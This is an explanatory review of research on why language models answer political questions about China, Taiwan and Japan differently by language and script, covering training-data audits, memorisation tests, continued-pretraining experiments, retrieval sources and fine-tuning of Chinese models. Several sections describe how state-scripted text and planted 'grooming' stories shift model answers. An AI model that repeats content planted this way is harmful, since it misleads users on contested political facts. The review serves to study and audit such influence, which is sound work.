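Waight and colleagues, whose audits found that models gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese, also looked for a cause in the training data. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text with about 189 million Chinese documents, for traces of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripted or selected. They compared the documents with roughly 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

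To compare two documents, they counted each run of five consecutive words and calculated the cosine similarity

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts. If each document contains 100 different runs and they share 20, the score is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that 86% involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other thought that 95% did.

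About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3.3% to 24.0% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. When Waight and colleagues ran the same search with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of the collection matched.

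A developer could not easily remove this material by excluding official websites, because only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other pages that repeated official wording.

These rates don't measure the share of text that the state wrote. Most matching pages contained only some overlapping passages, which inflates the 24% figure. But the search also missed a lot, because the two reference sets cover only some of the ways Beijing influences the press.

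The keywords included Xi, Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping but not Taiwan's president. Since CulturaX is public, a researcher could count how often 台湾地区领导人 ("leader of the Taiwan region") and 台湾总统 ("Taiwan president") appear in it, which would be more informative about Lai Ching-te's title than any match rate.

### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished this material from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and had it continue with the most likely tokens.

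A phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending was close enough to the real one. The number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one ending into the other, divided by the length of the longer ending, had to be below 0.4.

Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, many of which were copyright notices and disclaimers. One completion reproduced a slogan about Xi Jinping Thought character for character, including its call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the results.

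Waight and colleagues chose phrases that newspapers repeat often, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. The 3% to 10% range is therefore not an estimate of how much Chinese state media the models remember overall.

Official titles should be especially easy for models to learn for the same reason, though this is an inference, since the test did not examine titles. 台湾地区领导人 has only seven characters, and Beijing's press instructions encourage newspapers to repeat it unchanged. Each repetition makes a model trained on the text more likely to produce the same phrase. Criticism of a leader that each journalist words differently does not reinforce any single phrase. Waight and colleagues similarly expect institutions to influence models most when they word their key ideas consistently.

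But 總統 and "President" are fixed titles too, and newspapers in Taipei and London repeat them just as often. Repetition can explain why a model can produce both sides' titles for Lai, but not why it uses one over the other. That depends on which kind of text the question resembles, which in turn depends partly on the question's language.

### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether training on state-coordinated media changes a model's political answers, since a model could memorise slogans and still give the same answers. They continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on scripted news, on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, and on a random sample of other Chinese web text. They matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by topic and date.

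All the copies then received the same English post-training so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with answers from a copy that had received only the post-training.

A model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions almost 80% of the time. The margin of error for 144 questions is about six or seven percentage points, so the result is well above the 50% that would indicate no change.

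When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on 64,000 documents of ordinary web text. The copy trained on the same number of unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted articles called China a democracy.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news articles had a stronger effect than unscripted ones. This comparison is more informative because both kinds came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar events.

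The effect also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. The answer to a question about Lai in traditional characters could therefore draw partly on mainland newspapers, even if the user writes as people do in Taipei.

The experiment shows that state-coordinated media can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's or Claude's. Llama was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, and later training data tends to influence models more. In commercial pretraining, such articles are scattered among trillions of tokens. Waight and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how closely their procedure resembles a company's.

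They also point out that a company could hide the language effect by translating every question internally or by fine-tuning the model extensively. The training data could still influence the answers. A model that had learned Beijing's title for Lai might then use it in every language and so appear consistent.

### The same question in two Chinese scripts

A translated question never means exactly the same thing as the original, which weakens comparisons between English and Chinese. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided this problem by using identical Chinese questions written in simplified and traditional characters, including "Tell me about Taiwan" and "Tell me about Xi Jinping". The grammar and vocabulary stayed the same, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model receives different input.

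If censorship in mainland China has shaped what a model learned, its answers to questions in simplified characters should resemble censored text more closely. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored text with 91% accuracy. They found more censorship bias in simplified Chinese, and some evidence of it in every model they tested.

ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, differed between simplified and traditional Chinese characters. It mentioned only "some tense relations" with the Han majority when writing in simplified characters, but accused the Chinese government of genocide and described mass detention when writing in traditional ones.

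The classifier's errors probably don't explain the result. Suppose it misclassifies 9% of texts of each kind, in both scripts. If 60% of simplified answers and 30% of traditional answers really resembled censored text, it would report 58.2% and 33.6%. These errors would shrink the 30-point gap to 24.6 points, not create one. A more serious problem would arise if the classifier had partly learned to recognise mainland vocabulary, because an answer can use mainland vocabulary without omitting anything a censor would remove.

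This is the best evidence that pretraining text causes a language effect in Western models. Chinese content rules don't cover ChatGPT or Gemini, so they give the developers no reason to train different answers for simplified characters. The paper also searched Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use, and found pages from 325 of 326 sites that follow Chinese information controls.

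A title test could use the same method by asking in both scripts who Lai Ching-te is. If the existing answers to "Tell me about Taiwan" mention the island's president, researchers could compare the titles without running a new test.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* made a similar comparison with a Chinese model and added English. Huang, Lin and colleagues turned news stories in traditional Chinese into 1,200 general questions without names, places or dates. For instance, a story about a factory that lays off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. DeepSeek-R1's answers contained the most propaganda in simplified Chinese, less in traditional Chinese and almost none in English.

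A keyword filter is unlikely to have caused this pattern, because questions about downsizing contain no keywords for it to catch. The model's weights are a more likely source. R1 was also unlikely to mention a leader when answering these questions, so its answers can't show whether the titles it gives leaders follow the same pattern.

The comparison between scripts isolates the effect of script less well than the one in the censorship study, because an OpenAI model translated the questions into simplified Chinese and may have replaced Taiwanese words with mainland ones as well as changing the characters. The threshold for propaganda was also low. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of propaganda, and an answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 on any of them.

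Huang and colleagues noticed that R1 sometimes replied in simplified characters to a question in traditional ones. Testers should therefore record the script of both the question and the answer. Otherwise, they might mistake 台湾地区领导人 for R1's usual title in traditional Chinese when the model had switched entirely to mainland conventions.

### Which web pages the models cite

Retrieval can change the title a model gives a leader long after pretraining. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026) compared models' answers with the sources they named. In August 2026, its author, a director of the civic-technology group Code for Japan, asked nine models 15 yes-or-no questions about disputes between Japan and China. Each model answered every question ten times in Japanese, English and Chinese, explained its answer and listed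 the web addresses it relied on.

One question was whether the historical views of Sanae Takaichi's Japanese government show a revival of militarism. Beijing says they do, so "yes" counted as matching China's position. The measure does not assess whether an answer is correct, and it does not test contested titles, since nobody disputes that Takaichi is prime minister.

The institute collected 3,976 answers. Furuta (2026), in *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか*, reports that they matched China's position in 33.8% of cases when the question was in Chinese, 21.6% in English and 16.8% in Japanese. The Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek both exceeded 60% in Chinese, so the other seven can have averaged no more than about 26%. The overall Chinese-language figure therefore exaggerates how often a typical Western model matched China's position.

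The sources also changed with the language. *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳, 2026) reports that 22.0% of the addresses cited for questions in Chinese ended in ".cn", China's national domain. For questions in English, the models cited 8,471 sources, of which 690 came from Chinese state media and party newspapers and only 99 from 19 major Japanese news organisations.

One likely reason answers change with language is unequal access to sources. Most large Japanese newspapers and the public broadcaster NHK block AI companies' software from reading their sites, while Chinese state media do not. The institute also tested 52 Japanese government sites and found that eight, including the foreign ministry's, blocked a chatbot looking for pages to use in an answer. The test used Anthropic's system, so other chatbots may have had more success.

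Furuta gives results for several English questions. Each percentage is consistent with 90 answers, ten from each of the nine models.

| Subject of the English question | Answers citing a Japanese government site | Answers matching China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Senkaku islands, treated Fukushima water, ability to strike enemy bases | over 60% each | 0–1% each |
| Visits to the Yasukuni shrine | 24.4% | 86.7% |
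| Takaichi's remarks to parliament about Taiwan | 3.3% | 55.6% |
| Militarism and Takaichi's government | 2.2% | 62.2% |

The Yasukuni result is an exception to the table's apparent pattern, in which models match Tokyo's position when its explanations are available to them. Japan's foreign ministry has a page about the shrine, and the models cited government sites in nearly a quarter of their answers, but they matched China's position more often than on any other question.

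The subjects also differ in ways unrelated to web pages. International nuclear inspectors backed Japan's plan for the Fukushima water. The report's author suspects, according to an interview with Furuta, that such endorsements help explain why models rarely sided with China on the plan, even in Chinese. No comparable body has ruled on whether Takaichi's views are militaristic.

A source that a model lists may not have produced its answer. DeepSeek did no web searches in this test, so any web addresses it gave came from its weights. It still matched China's position in most of its answers in Chinese. Giving a model different pages and checking whether its answer changes would test the effect of retrieval more directly.

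Retrieval probably affects titles most when a leader's title has changed recently. A model that finished its pretraining in 2025 can get Delcy Rodríguez's current title only from the pages it fetches, so the title it gives her may depend on whether it retrieves a newspaper from Caracas or one from Miami.

### Planted stories or missing coverage

Governments might also publish false stories so that chatbots learn or retrieve them, a tactic known as grooming. Chatbots might instead repeat false claims because of a data void, a topic on which a search finds little reliable text. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, using claims from Pravda, a network of websites linked to the Kremlin.

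Testers in Manchester and Bern entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot for every prompt, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the citation to support a false claim.

All 34 citations of Pravda came in response to narrow prompts, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because reputable outlets had published little on the narrow topics, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

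Their results support this for well-known claims, but for obscure ones it is harder to separate the effect of planted stories from that of missing coverage. If a propagandist publishes a story that nobody else covers, a search engine will find only that page, both because someone planted it and because there is no other coverage. A government can also create a gap in coverage, either deliberately by censoring other accounts or accidentally, as Japan's foreign ministry may have done by blocking chatbots.

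The test can't show a language effect because every prompt was in English. Data voids might cause one, since a subject can have good coverage in one language and almost none in another. But a void is a poor explanation for a model calling Volodymyr Zelensky "head of the Kyiv regime", because thousands of reliable pages call him president in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Voids are more likely to affect titles in the first hours after a coup or a disputed oath, or the title of a claimant whom few foreign newspapers mention.

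In the four sessions, two answers to the same prompt from ChatGPT, Copilot or Grok disagreed about the false claim only 3% to 4% of the time, compared with 17% for Gemini.

### Retraining Chinese models in Japan

Companies rarely publish the examples they use in post-training, but many Chinese developers let anyone download their models and train them further. If further training removes a behaviour, that behaviour did not depend entirely on pretraining.

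In *日本向けにファインチューニングされた中国系大規模言語モデルに北京の検閲は残るか？*, Ito and Takaguchi tested four models fine-tuned from Chinese models for the Japanese market. They asked politically sensitive questions in simplified Chinese, the language in which the original models were most likely to have learned to avoid them. The Japanese versions evaded far fewer questions than the originals, though some refusals and signs of censorship remained.

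Fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining, so if it can undo most of the evasion, the Chinese companies probably introduced it in post-training. But a model that stops evading a question about Taiwan could still call Lai the "leader of the Taiwan region".

Figures from the Japan Institute of International Affairs suggest that retraining can also change the positions a model takes. The institute tested nine models, including Kimi and Namazu, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built on Kimi K2.6. In Japanese, 40.0% of Kimi's answers matched China's position, compared with 18.7% of Namazu's. Furuta reports that Namazu's rate was also lower in English and Chinese, so the change was not limited to the language of its main customers. The two services may also differ in how they search the web, which could account for some of the gap.

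Pretraining alone does not easily explain Kimi's answers about Xinjiang. When asked in Chinese whether serious human rights abuses occur there, it denied them nine times out of ten. In English and Japanese, it refused to answer all ten times. English-language newspapers have reported extensively on the abuses, so a model that only reproduced its English training text would answer yes. The refusals suggest that the company trained Kimi to avoid the question or put a filter in front of the model.

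DeepSeek's answers to the same question changed within weeks. In July 2026, it denied the abuses in nine of ten Chinese answers, but in August it did so only once. A change that large would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries, and DeepSeek had no web search to find new pages. The institute concluded that the company had changed the model. An audit of Chinese titles therefore needs to record the date and model version, since a result from July may be wrong by August.

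### Downloaded models and hosted chatbots

A refusal from a chatbot on a company's website may come from the model's weights, from hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, or from a separate filter. A tester can narrow this down by downloading the weights and asking the same questions on their own computer. If the hosted chatbot blocks a question about Lai while the downloaded model answers with "leader of the Taiwan region", the title came from the weights and the refusal came from the company's software.

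The versions have to match for this to work, but companies often update a hosted chatbot without releasing the new weights, and a smaller downloadable model may share a name with the larger one on the website. The tester should also turn off web search at first and use the same randomness settings.

Some developers also publish a base model, which has gone through pretraining but not post-training. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so a tester might give it the opening of a short biography of Lai and see which title it writes. Suppose the tester did this for one company's models and measured the distance between the English and Chinese titles, counting refusals as a separate category. These numbers are invented.

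| Version | Distance between English and Chinese |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 |
| Downloaded model after post-training | 0.10 |
| Hosted chatbot, search off | 0.45 |
| Hosted chatbot, search on | 0.50 |

In this example, pretraining produced a moderate difference, and post-training removed most of it by teaching the model one approved title in both languages. The hosted software then added a larger difference, perhaps because its word list includes 台湾总统 but not "president of Taiwan". A tester who saw only the last row might wrongly attribute this larger difference to the training data.

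Questions blocked by a filter never reach the search engine, so retrieval will seem to have little effect in a language with many refusals. Testing a service with search on and the filter off would give a better estimate of retrieval's effect, but usually only the company can do that.

### Do Chinese companies tailor English answers for foreigners?

Ko's first benchmark scores led to the claim that Chinese developers deliberately tune their models to promote Beijing's narratives to English speakers. If they did, pro-Beijing answers should be at least as common in English as in Chinese, and more common on subjects where Beijing wants to persuade foreigners.

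Most of the evidence is against the idea that Chinese developers wrote special answers for foreigners. DeepSeek-R1's propaganda nearly disappeared in English, though the questions in that test were not about sensitive events. Kimi declined to discuss abuses in Xinjiang in English rather than giving the government's account of them. Waight and colleagues did find that R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of their prompts in both languages. This is strong evidence that a model's origin affects its answers, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek tailored them for foreigners.

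A simpler explanation is that the company trains approved answers mostly in Chinese, and the large amount of English text with a different view weakens their effect on answers in English. The model should then favour Beijing in both languages, but more strongly in Chinese, even if the company has no plan for foreign audiences.

A company might also do the opposite and soften its English answers to attract foreign customers. This is harder to rule out because it would produce the same pattern as the simpler explanation. Base models could help separate the two. If a base model already favours Beijing much less in English, the company had no need to soften its answers. If the difference appears only after post-training, deliberate softening becomes more plausible, although a shortage of English examples could have the same effect.

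### Which causes matter for which titles

The script experiment makes training data the most convincing explanation for why Western models answer differently in Chinese and English. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from state-coordinated media, because Chinese writers who never saw a government script may also describe their country more favourably than foreigners do, and censorship removes criticism without adding any official text.

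Post-training seems to matter more than pretraining for Chinese models' answers on subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. It can explain why the models favour Beijing even in English, although most English training text doesn't, and why developers in Japan were able to remove much of the evasion. Pretraining may still contribute, because Chinese developers also filter the text used for it.

The balance should also depend on the leader. Each side's newspapers have kept their own title for Lai for years, so a Western model could change his title with the script even when search is off. For Rodríguez, the date of a model's source pages probably matters more than their language. A Chinese company has little reason to train its model to use an approved title for Zelensky, so if the model changes his title in Russian, the most likely causes are Russian training text and the Russian pages it retrieves.
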